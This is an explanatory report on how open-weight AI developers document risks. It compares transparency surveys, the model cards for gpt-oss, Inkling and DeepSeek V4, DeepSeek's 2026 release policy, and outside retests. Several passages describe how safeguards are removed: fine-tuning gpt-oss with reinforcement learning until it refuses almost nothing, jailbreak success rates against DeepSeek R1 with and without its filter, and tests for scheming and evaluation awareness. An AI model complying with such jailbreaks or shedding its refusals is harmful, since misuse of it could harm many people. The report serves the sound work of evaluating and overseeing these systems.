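The average score for release documents fell from 0.69 in the first quarter of 2024 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the third. In that last quarter, the score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, for sensitive content from 0.55 to 1.36, and for privacy from 0 to 0.64. The score for environmental costs kept falling, from 0.27 to 0.18.

The recovery rests on only 11 releases, so a few careful developers could account for it. The decline could also reflect which developers happened to release models in each quarter. Reuel and colleagues still found a decline when they compared each developer with its own earlier releases, which is a more reliable comparison. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. Google and Anthropic followed a similar pattern.

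Some results appear only after a model's release. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing it, and Google and Mistral took between six and eighteen months to publish environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large. Late results are better than none, but many people have already chosen a model before they appear.

### Do developers disclose more when they release the weights?

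Reuel and colleagues tested whether developers that release their weights also disclose more about other things. They used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of openness while controlling for the type of organization, its country, the year and other factors. They found a clear effect only for financial costs, where open weights roughly doubled the odds of a higher score (95% interval 1.2 to 3.3 times). The estimate for environmental costs was similar, at 1.8 times, but its interval just includes no effect.

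There was no clear difference between open and closed models on the behavior topics. The odds of a higher score on bias were 1.2 times as high for open models as for closed ones, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.1, and the odds on sensitive content were slightly lower for open models. These intervals are wide enough that there could still be a moderate effect.

The regression also can't isolate what developers themselves do when they release weights. For each topic, it gives one estimate of openness for developers' and outsiders' reports combined, and outsiders supplied nearly two thirds of the scores.

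### Safeguards suited to open weights

Casper and colleagues asked a narrower question that matters more to anyone worried about modified copies. They looked for five kinds of safeguard in the technical reports and model cards of ten language model families:

- filtering or choosing training data for safety
- tamper-resistant training, which aims to make a model's safeguards hard to remove
- modified-copy tests
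- staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually before publishing the weights
- provenance methods, such as watermarks in the weights, which help people trace where a model came from

The sample consists of the most downloaded model family from each of the ten organizations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released language models in 2025. Neither Meta nor Mistral is among the ten organizations.

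Six of the ten developers mentioned choosing data for safety. IBM gave this a whole section in the documents for Granite 3.3. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft wrote about a paragraph each for gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4, while Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Some of these passages are about later safety training rather than filtering the original training data, and the effects of filtering are the most likely to survive fine-tuning.

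Only OpenAI reported testing modified copies of its model, in a separate paper on gpt-oss. No developer mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or provenance. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, LG's EXAONE-Deep, and LLaDA-8B from the research group GSAI-ML mentioned none of the five safeguards.

The researchers also examined six image and video model families because other studies had linked such models to deepfakes. The developers of FLUX and Wan2.x wrote one to three sentences about choosing data for safety. The documents for Stable Diffusion 1.x, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video mentioned none of the safeguards. Across all 16 families and five safeguards, developers had written something for 9 of the 80 combinations of family and safeguard.

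Casper and colleagues explain that a blank in this table may mean the developer did not use the safeguard, used it without writing it up, or found that no good method exists yet. They did not judge the substance of what developers wrote, and they say the table is not a scorecard. It omits ordinary measures such as training a model to refuse, as well as the separate filter models that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released.

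The most likely explanation depends on the safeguard. In outsiders' tests, even the best tamper-resistant training has held up for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, so a developer could reasonably decide not to use it. The lack of modified-copy tests is harder to excuse. They have no standard procedure, but fine-tuning away a model's safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, which any company able to train the model can afford. Some developers may have run such a test and withheld an embarrassing result.

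### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, ten of which concern risks and mitigations. It included one flagship model from each company, and five of these were open-weight: AI21 Labs' Jamba 1.6, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek's R1, IBM's Granite 3.3 and Meta's Llama 4. Google, Mistral and OpenAI also publish open-weight models, but the index scored them on closed ones.

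A company earns a point when its disclosure meets a written definition. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion, then gave the company a chance to respond. The definitions can be demanding. A test counts as reproducible only if the company publishes both the code and the prompts. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the same project, gives DeepSeek no point on how it acquired its training data, although the company had stated that the base model was trained only on web pages and e-books.

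The next table shows how many companies earned each point. The counts come from the lists and company scores in the paper.

| What the company must disclose | All 13 companies | The 5 with open-weight flagships |
|---|---|---|
| Risks it considered | 9 | 4 |
| Risk tests done before release, with results at release | 4 | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 | 1 |
| Outside bodies that tested the model before release | 2 | 1 |
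| Outside parties contracted to evaluate risks | 5 | 2 |
| Mitigations added after the main training | 8 | 3 |
| Which risk each mitigation addresses | 5 | 2 |
| Measured effect of the mitigations | 3 | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those measurements | 0 | 0 |
| Measures against theft of the weights | 8 | 2 |

Most companies list the risks they considered, but few report measuring them, though 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do. The final indicator, which covers protecting model weights, is an odd fit for open-weight models, since AI21 Labs and IBM earned a point on it even though they release their weights.

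IBM earned nine of these ten points, AI21 Labs six, DeepSeek two, Meta one and Alibaba none. The five average 3.6, compared with 3.4 for the eight companies with closed flagships. Across all 100 indicators, the open-weight group scores higher on average, but Wan and colleagues found that most of its lead comes from disclosures about data, computing power and other training inputs. This fits the regression by Reuel and colleagues, in which openness was associated with more detail about costs but had no clear effect on the other topics.

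The average total for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter. But some companies did disclose less. Meta's total fell from 60 to 31. It had listed the categories of risk it considered for Llama 2, but published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4.

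Companies disclose more when asked. After seeing their first scores, companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators on average, and their totals rose by almost ten points. For example, an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their model weights from theft found that 11 had published nothing on the subject by the end of 2024. When Wan and colleagues asked, some companies made new disclosures, and 8 of the 13 earned the point. At least some of the blanks in surveys like Casper's must therefore reflect missing documentation.

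Others may be gaps in the search. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, the researchers searched for public information themselves and also had an AI agent search. The agent found material the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company, and it missed material they had found on 4 to 16.

The index covers more than release documents, because companies can supply answers directly. IBM, AI21 Labs and Meta wrote their own reports for it, while the researchers compiled those for Alibaba and DeepSeek. Company-written reports scored about twice as high on average, partly because they contained information that outsiders could not have found. Someone who downloads Granite and reads only its model card may therefore not see all the information behind IBM's score. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed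 to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

IBM's answer on risk testing is a successful disclosure. It gives specific scores for seven harms on a test called ATTAQ, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information, where higher is better. The index also counts IBM's risk tests as reproducible. However, the answer names Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, while the index lists IBM's flagship as Granite 3.3. A reader who wants to know how the newer model behaves would have to run the test on it.

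### Why the rankings differ

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) reports experts' grades for the safety practices of eight companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored well above Z.ai, xAI, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, with the widest gaps in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Four of the five trailing companies had open-weight flagships, and none of the leading three did. Open-weight developers look worse here than in the transparency index, but the eight companies did not include IBM and AI21 Labs, the two that did best in that index. None of these comparisons covers a model released in 2026.

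| Developer | Reuel and colleagues: average detail (0 to 3) | Casper and colleagues: safeguards mentioned (of 5) | Wan and colleagues: points on risks and mitigations (of 10) | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | 1 | 3 (closed model) | Leading group |
| Meta | 1.18 | Not covered | 1 | Trailing group |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | 0 | 2 | Trailing group |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | 2 | 7 (closed model) | Leading group |
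| IBM | 0.71 | 1 | 9 | Not covered |
| Alibaba | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | Trailing group |
| Mistral | 0.32 | Not covered | 1 (closed model) | Not covered |
| Z.ai | 0.29 | 0 | Not covered | Trailing group |

Alibaba, Mistral and Z.ai do poorly in every survey that includes them. The only exception is the few sentences Alibaba wrote about its training data. The researchers agree that developers very rarely publish enough information for someone else to repeat a risk test.

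The two surveys that give seemingly contradictory results for Meta cover different periods. Reuel and colleagues averaged scores for eight releases going back to OPT in 2022, when Meta reported a good deal about bias and emissions, while Wan and colleagues scored only Llama 4. Someone deciding whether to use a current Meta model should give more weight to Wan and colleagues' lower score.

IBM's release documents scored only 0.71 for detail on social impacts, but the company answered the transparency index's questions more fully than any other. Anthropic, which has no open-weight models, averages 0.51 on social impacts but earns seven of the ten points on risks and mitigations. The choice of topics affects these scores, because Anthropic's work on dangerous capabilities can raise only the second.

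Casper's table covers the safeguards most relevant to someone choosing an open-weight model, but a developer can fill an entry with one vague sentence. Reuel's scores better measure how specific the documents are, but they don't cover weapons, hacking or modified copies. No survey has yet applied a scale like Reuel's to the safeguards in Casper's table.

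## What do recent flagship releases actually say?

Developers of recent open-weight models differ widely in how much they write about risk. OpenAI published safety test scores for gpt-oss, released in August 2025, and a study of copies that its staff had retrained for harmful purposes. DeepSeek's 2026 model cards contain almost nothing about misuse, though a policy the company published in December may change this. Thinking Machines, an American company that released its Inkling models in 2026, describes its tests and names its outside testers, but it sums up its internal test results in a single phrase.

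### Four releases side by side

The table below compares four releases from these three developers. It draws on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), DeepSeek's technical documentation for V4 (2026), and Thinking Machines' blog post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). For DeepSeek's later model, V4.1-Flash, it uses the release note and the model card as reproduced in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*, a converted copy of the model. The DeepSeek columns don't cover the company's technical reports.

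The entries are one reading of these documents and don't come from a published survey. They cover only three developers and omit others such as Alibaba, Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai, so the surveys across developers are a better guide to what is typical.

| | gpt-oss (August 2025) | DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | Inkling (2026) | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
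| Hazards named | Weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement, harmful content, bias, false statements | Personal data in the training data | Weapons, hacking, general misuse, self-harm, eating disorders, child safety, sabotage | None |
| Safety tests | Named benchmarks | Unspecified tests of the training data | Three internal sets of tests, four outside testers | None; hacking benchmarks appear as measures of skill |
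| Results | Scores, set beside those of OpenAI's closed models | None | Internal results "in line with other open-weight models" | None on safety |
| Mitigations | Filtering out weapons material, training the model to refuse | Screening for personal data | Data curation and staged access, discussed in general terms | None |
| Concrete failures | False answers to about half of a set of questions about people | None | None given for the internal tests | None |
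| Test of a retrained copy | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Where the information is | A separate PDF and a research paper | A separate PDF | A blog post | |

None of the substantial risk information in the table comes from a model's download page. OpenAI published its gpt-oss model card as a separate PDF, and the Hugging Face page is much shorter and covers how to run and adapt the model. That page includes one useful warning, that developers should not show the model's written-out reasoning to end users. The reason, given in the PDF, is that OpenAI did not train the model to keep harmful or false material out of that reasoning.

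Thinking Machines makes one of the most specific statements in these documents when it describes testing Inkling on "harmful prompts paired with benign look-alikes across 17 languages", with text, image and audio inputs. Without the look-alikes, a model could score perfectly by refusing everything. But the statement is barely checkable, because the test is the company's own and the description includes neither the number of prompts nor a score.

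DeepSeek makes one of the most generic risk statements in its documentation for V4, writing that it will "strictly comply with laws and regulations" on intellectual property, trade secrets and privacy. Any developer could write this about any model, so readers learn nothing from it about how V4 behaves.

OpenAI's PDF reports the clearest failures. On PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, the larger gpt-oss model gave false answers 49% of the time and the smaller one 53%, compared with 36% for OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test, so outsiders can't repeat it exactly. OpenAI also reported that both models were generally worse than o4-mini at following a developer's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them. A company building a customer service tool can respond to that by adding its own checks.

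### OpenAI's test of a maliciously retrained copy

Anyone can retrain open weights, so OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled and well-funded attacker could make gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

The team first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers it is rewarded for, and rewarded it for complying. The resulting model refused almost nothing. This step removes a safeguard but teaches the model little that is new, so the team then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they had it practise on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises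 in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

OpenAI then compared the retrained gpt-oss with both closed and open-weight models. It did worse in both fields than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the capability level at which the company's internal rules require stronger safeguards. In biology, it did slightly better on some tests than existing open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, but on most tests those models came close to matching it without any retraining. OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights would not substantially advance what people could already do with open models.

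The argument depends on the attacker in the study being stronger than any real one. If OpenAI, with its own training methods and large computing budget, could not raise the model to the "High" level, then a criminal group with fewer resources presumably could not either. This is a sensible way to test a model that cannot be recalled after release.

But the result becomes less reliable over time, because an attacker can keep the weights for years and apply training methods or supporting software that did not exist in August 2025. The study also covered only two fields. OpenAI did not retrain gpt-oss to be as good as possible at fraud or encouraging self-harm, for example, where a less capable model could still do a great deal of damage. And OpenAI set the "High" threshold itself, so someone who thinks it is too lenient will not find the comparison with o3 very reassuring.

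OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group examined the results and agreed that the retrained model had not reached "High" in either field. External reviewers, including the evaluator METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, reviewed the method. OpenAI gave them a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent. For example, OpenAI added a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols and replaced an outdated virology test.

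Those figures are unusually good disclosure, because readers can see that reviewers had real influence and that OpenAI rejected half of their suggestions. The reviewers are named, so a journalist or regulator can ask them whether the account is fair. Outsiders can also retrain the public weights. OpenAI had good reason not to publish training tasks chosen for their relevance to biological weapons, so outsiders would need their own data.

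### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines describes a similar study, in which it fine-tuned Inkling to bring out its worst-case capabilities. The study was one of three parts of its assessment of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small.

The company also ran three sets of internal tests. The first measured what the models knew about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The third was the test in 17 languages. In all three sets, the company found its models "in line with" other open-weight models.

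Readers learn much less from this phrase than from the description of the tests. It doesn't identify the other models, which matters because open-weight models vary widely in how readily they comply with harmful requests. It could mean that Inkling refused nearly all the harmful prompts or that Inkling and its competitors all complied with many of them, and a single table of scores would show which is true.

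Four outside organizations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked broadly for violations of the developer's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including in conversations about suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell it was being tested. Naming the testers and what each one tested makes the account easier to check, because anyone can ask FAR.AI, for example, whether it did the work. Most developers in the surveys disclosed less than this.

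Thinking Machines concluded from the three parts together that releasing Inkling "was not likely to add material risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company acknowledges that it isn't enough for a model to be no more capable than its rivals. It also considered whether Inkling might make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, because it handles images and sound, is easy to customize, or is more accessible.

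It also expresses hope of reducing dangerous knowledge by selecting training data or intervening after the main training, but acknowledges that this is an active research question and not an established solution. It proposes widening access in stages, for example by offering a model first through a monitored service or to vetted defenders. Casper's team had found no mention of staged release in the documents of 16 model families, but a developer has now at least raised the idea in a public account of its plans.

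### The trouble with comparing a model to its rivals

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justify a release partly by arguing that it adds little to the risk from models that people can already download. This argument has some force, because withholding a model does little to stop an attacker who can get an equally capable one elsewhere, and it deprives everyone else of the benefits. Comparative claims can also be easier to check than absolute ones, since anyone with enough computing power can run the same test on two downloadable models, while calling a model "safe" requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

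When developers measure a model's risk against that of models already available, the baseline can rise with each release. If ten developers in turn each released a model slightly better at hacking than the one before, each could truthfully write that its model added little risk, even though the tenth might be far more dangerous than the first. A developer can avoid this problem by also setting a fixed limit, as OpenAI did with its "High" threshold. DeepSeek's new policy also combines the two approaches, but the company's earlier documents included neither.

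### DeepSeek's cards before the policy

The V4 documentation is an eight-page PDF that covers both versions of the model, Pro and Flash. It lists a publication date of 27 April 2026 and an update date of 24 April. It describes the architecture, licence, intended uses and training data, but does not mention weapons, hacking, harmful content, bias or false answers.

DeepSeek discusses only one hazard, personal information in the training data. It writes that it excludes credit card numbers and other identifying details, but that some personal information may remain because the data are so extensive. It uses unnamed "technical measures" to remove this information and runs tests before training. The admission is honest and fairly specific, but outsiders can't check how well the screening worked because DeepSeek doesn't describe the measures or the test results.

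In the entry for acceptable use, DeepSeek refers customers who use V4 through its own service to its terms of service. For people who download the weights, DeepSeek states only that the model has an MIT licence, which is very permissive and doesn't list any forbidden uses. DeepSeek therefore sets rules only for the users it can monitor. That may simply be realistic, since it could hardly enforce rules for anyone else.

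V4.1-Flash followed in September 2026. In the release note, DeepSeek (2026) promotes the model's speed, lower memory use and prices but does not mention risk. The model card has no risk section either in AMAImedia's copy, which seems complete because it includes DeepSeek's citation and contact address.

The card does contain information that matters for safety, but DeepSeek presents it as good news. It appears in a long table of benchmark scores, where a reader looking for a heading about risk would miss it. The model scores 88.1% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known security flaws in real software. The previous Flash model scored 76.7%. On another hacking benchmark, ExploitGym, the score rose from 1.8% to 15.3%. A security specialist could infer from these figures that the new model would be considerably more useful to both attackers and network defenders.

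The card also contains checkable statements about DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek gives the sampling settings and identifies the software in which the model worked. For DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, it also reports the number of attempts per task and provides step-by-step instructions for reproducing the result. Nothing technical prevents the company from documenting a safety test in the same way.

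In October, DeepSeek replaced the weights again. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, the new version has the same architecture and settings but does better on several benchmarks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 31.2% to 42.3%. That is a large change for what the guide calls a minor update, and any safety result from September would need rechecking.

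DeepSeek has since paid for an outside assessment by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November, covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The report provides far more risk information than anything DeepSeek published with the models. But it concerns the August version of V4-Pro. DeepSeek had already announced in its September release note that it was phasing out that model and would send its customers' requests to V4.1-Flash instead. People who follow the company's recommendation will be using a model that the assessment doesn't cover.

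### The policy of 3 December 2026

One week after that assessment, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy for managing systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation here means influencing people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, for example through deception. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

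DeepSeek will place each new model in one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, mitigations, and approval by an ethics committee |
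| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | A written internal record of a sufficient safety margin, and approval by the committee |

The frontier consists of the most capable closed models. A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept, and the safety margin is the gap between that line and the risk remaining after mitigations. DeepSeek assigns a tier separately for each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is sensible because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be exceptionally good at hacking.

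*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports the policy's most important provision for open weights: DeepSeek must test every model intended for open release in all four areas without the filters it runs on its own servers. DeepSeek will also decide separately whether to offer a model as a service and whether to publish its weights.

Testing without filters is a clear improvement on testing the hosted service, but it falls short of OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, which included retrained copies. A model without server filters still has any tendency to refuse that it learned in training. None of the press accounts of the policy mentions a test of retrained copies.

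The gap matters because DeepSeek itself distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the company will test both, along with how well the mitigations work. DeepSeek reportedly reasons that a model able to deceive people poses a different risk if it has no tendency to do so. This is true of a hosted model, but with open weights, somebody else can change the tendency while the capability remains. Capability results should therefore count for much more in a decision to release weights.

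If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can postpone the release, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. The company says it remains committed to open weights, partly because defenders benefit from running and studying models themselves.

The tiers also use the moving standard described above. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 6 to 12 months. At that pace, a hacking ability that puts a model in L3 today could be common among open-weight models in a year or so, and a new model with the same ability would then fall into L1 and need no red-line analysis. This is reasonable if the main question is how much risk one more model adds, but less reassuring to anyone who thinks some abilities should not be available for download.

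### What an outsider could check

The tests without server filters would be the easiest part of the policy for outsiders to check, because anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters. If DeepSeek names its benchmarks and settings, as it did for DeepSWE, others can run the same tests and compare results.

They could also check the tier if DeepSeek names the reference models. The scores for V4.1-Flash show how much those names matter. DeepSeek released the model before publishing the policy and has not announced the model's tier, but the model card has results from three hacking benchmarks. The last column below applies the policy's definitions to each benchmark.

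| Benchmark | V4.1-Flash | Best other open-weight model listed | Best closed model listed | Tier this would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 88.1 | 84.5 (GLM-5.3) | 84.5 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | L3 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 62.8 | 56.4 (V4-Pro) | 74.3 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | L2 |
| ExploitGym | 15.3 | 15.0 (GLM-5.3) | 33.7 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | L2 |

So the same model could face either the L2 or the L3 conditions, depending on which benchmark DeepSeek relied on. The tier would also depend on which closed model DeepSeek took as its reference for the frontier. The card doesn't list Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to Thinking Machines, found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers in April 2026. Compared with that model, V4.1-Flash might be in L2 on all three benchmarks. A reader who learned only the tier couldn't tell which comparison DeepSeek had used.

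The safety margin is much harder to check. DeepSeek will record it internally, and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits. "Sufficient margin" therefore means that DeepSeek's experts were satisfied. They may well be right, but an outsider who disagreed could not show they were wrong without a number for the red line or the remaining risk.

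The people who approve a release are mostly insiders as well. The ethics committee will have at least seven members from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts if it considers them necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that test models must be independent of those that release them, which should help. But outsiders can't observe that separation, and they won't normally learn about models the committee rejected. 刘 says it is unclear whether companies will keep such voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

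According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's future model cards must include a confirmation statement explaining which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish the weights. ChinaTechNews also reports that the company has not committed to publishing the full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. None of the other press accounts reports either point, and ChinaTechNews wrongly places the Hangzhou company in Beijing, so the details deserve some caution.

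A confirmation statement could be very useful or nearly worthless, depending on its detail. "We assessed cyberattack risk and found it acceptable" would satisfy the requirement as reported, but would be about as informative as the sentence on obeying the law in the V4 documentation. To be checkable, the statement would need to name the tier in each risk area, the reference models, the benchmarks, the scores and the exact version of the weights. DeepSeek already publishes most of these when it advertises a model's abilities. The company has said that a larger model, V4.1-Pro, is coming, and its card may be the first major test of what DeepSeek is willing to include in the statement.

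## Do the claims hold up when outsiders test the models?

In the few cases where outsiders reran developers' tests of open-weight models, the published scores mostly held up, but nearly all of those tests covered science and mathematics. The release documents usually contained no safety claims that outside testers could confirm or refute.

### What an outsider needs to rerun a test

Outsiders can test the exact version of an open-weight model that the developer released. With a closed model, they can't see whether a filter blocked a prompt or whether the company has changed the model since testing it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many refusals are due to an added filter, used three open-weight models in some experiments to rule out a hidden filter.

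To check a claim, an outsider needs the weights and also details like those in the Heron-8B statement: the exact version, the test set, the prompts, the judge and any outside filter. The developer also has to state the scoring rule, including what counts as a refusal, and the sampling settings, such as the number of attempts and the temperature (how much randomness goes into each answer).

Even a small difference between versions of a model can affect test results. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) covers five models from Google, Meta and Mistral, in compressed copies that store each weight in four bits. The author acknowledges that this compression may explain part of the models' failure to understand altered prompts, so a developer that had tested full-precision weights could fairly dispute the result.

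*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) reports that requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons succeeded 13% of the time against the most secure of ten models and 94% of the time against the least secure. It lists the least secure model as "mistral-small-latest", a name that Mistral reassigns to each new version, so readers can't tell from the name alone which weights to download.

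The number of attempts can greatly change a test's result. If a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals) works 5% of the time, a tester who tries it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens this kind of mismatch between tests to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

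Test results also depend on which model judges the answers and how they are scored. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says DeepSeek replaced the judge for HarmBench, a public safety test, because the original, smaller judge model gave unreliable results. DeepSeek also counted automatic refusals by a company's filter as safe answers. In the experiments in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, an empty reply counts as a refusal, so a technical fault could be mistaken for caution.

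Outsiders can't check some claims even with the weights. A tester may find that a model knows little about nerve agents, but can't work out how many pages the developer removed from the training data, or whether it removed any. The weights also contain no record of how many people took part in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) or which results the developer left out. Stanford CRFM quotes a DeepSeek statement that the company "did not intentionally include" synthetic data generated by OpenAI in one phase of training. To check what DeepSeek intended, an outsider would need its internal records or the cooperation of its staff.

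### How big a gap contradicts a claim?

Suppose a model card states that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and an outsider measures 88%. Whether this contradicts the card depends on how many prompts each side used. The standard error, roughly the size of gap that luck alone would typically produce, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / n₁ + 0.88 × 0.12 / n₂)

where n₁ is the developer's number of prompts and n₂ is the outsider's.

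| Developer's prompts | Outsider's prompts | Standard error | The 7-point gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 3.9 points | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.2 points | 5.7 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 5.0 points | 1.4 |

Researchers usually treat a gap of less than about two standard errors as compatible with chance. If the developer and the outsider each used 100 prompts, both could therefore be reporting honestly on the same model, but with 1,000 prompts each, chance is no longer a believable explanation for the gap.

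In the last row, the card omits the sample size, so the developer's 95% might mean 19 refusals out of 20. A model that really refuses 88% of the time would do at least that well in about 29% of 20-prompt tests. An outsider therefore can't clearly contradict the card, however many prompts they run.

The formula assumes that the developer and the outsider drew their prompts at random from the same kind of requests. If the outsider reruns the developer's prompts, comparing the answers one by one can reveal smaller differences. A gap of 5.7 standard errors doesn't show that the developer was wrong, because the outsider may have used a stricter judge or a different copy of the model.

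### DeepSeek R1 with and without its filter

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave it 50 common jailbreak prompts, and it blocked none of them (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26% of the time. With only 50 prompts, a model that resists as many as 7% of such prompts could plausibly fail every one, but chance can't explain the difference between R1's 100% failure rate and o1-preview's 26%.

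DeepSeek had not yet published a safety claim that this test could refute. The safety report in *DeepSeek-R1* includes results recorded in April 2025, so the company must have finished it after the release. The report is much more specific than most developers' reports. DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 across both languages. They also combined questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades on more than 95% of a sample.

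DeepSeek reported results for the model alone and for the model with the filter used on DeepSeek's own service. The filter flags conversations that contain suspicious keywords, and another model reviews them.

| DeepSeek's own tests of R1 | Model alone | With DeepSeek's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to direct questions | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| Unsafe answers under jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| HarmBench score (higher is safer) | 35.0 | 89.3 |

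People who download R1 get only the model. DeepSeek advises companies that run it to add a similar filter and publishes the full instructions for the reviewing model, so they can copy that part of the filter. This is one of the most useful risk disclosures from an open-weight developer, although it came months after the first users got R1.

Two other tests support DeepSeek's figures for the model without the filter. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, found evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than the older DeepSeek-V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 without the filter gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbreak prompts, less than half R1's rate.

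The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, carried out the other test. In September 2025, it reported that R1-0528, an updated version of R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the agency ran the weights on its own machines, so DeepSeek's filter did not affect the results. The 94% and DeepSeek's 85.9% come from different versions and prompts, so the difference between them means little, but both are far above 4.3%.

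DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench score to its answers to questions about intellectual property. For example, R1 supplies the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" on request. This explanation is reasonable for HarmBench, which combines song lyrics and far more serious harms in one score. But it can't account for much of the 85.9%, because intellectual property is only a small part of the test behind that figure.

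### Accurate scores that give a flattering picture

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to check that it was running the model correctly. It then ran nine benchmarks, including two with non-public questions, as part of a suite it had committed to in advance.

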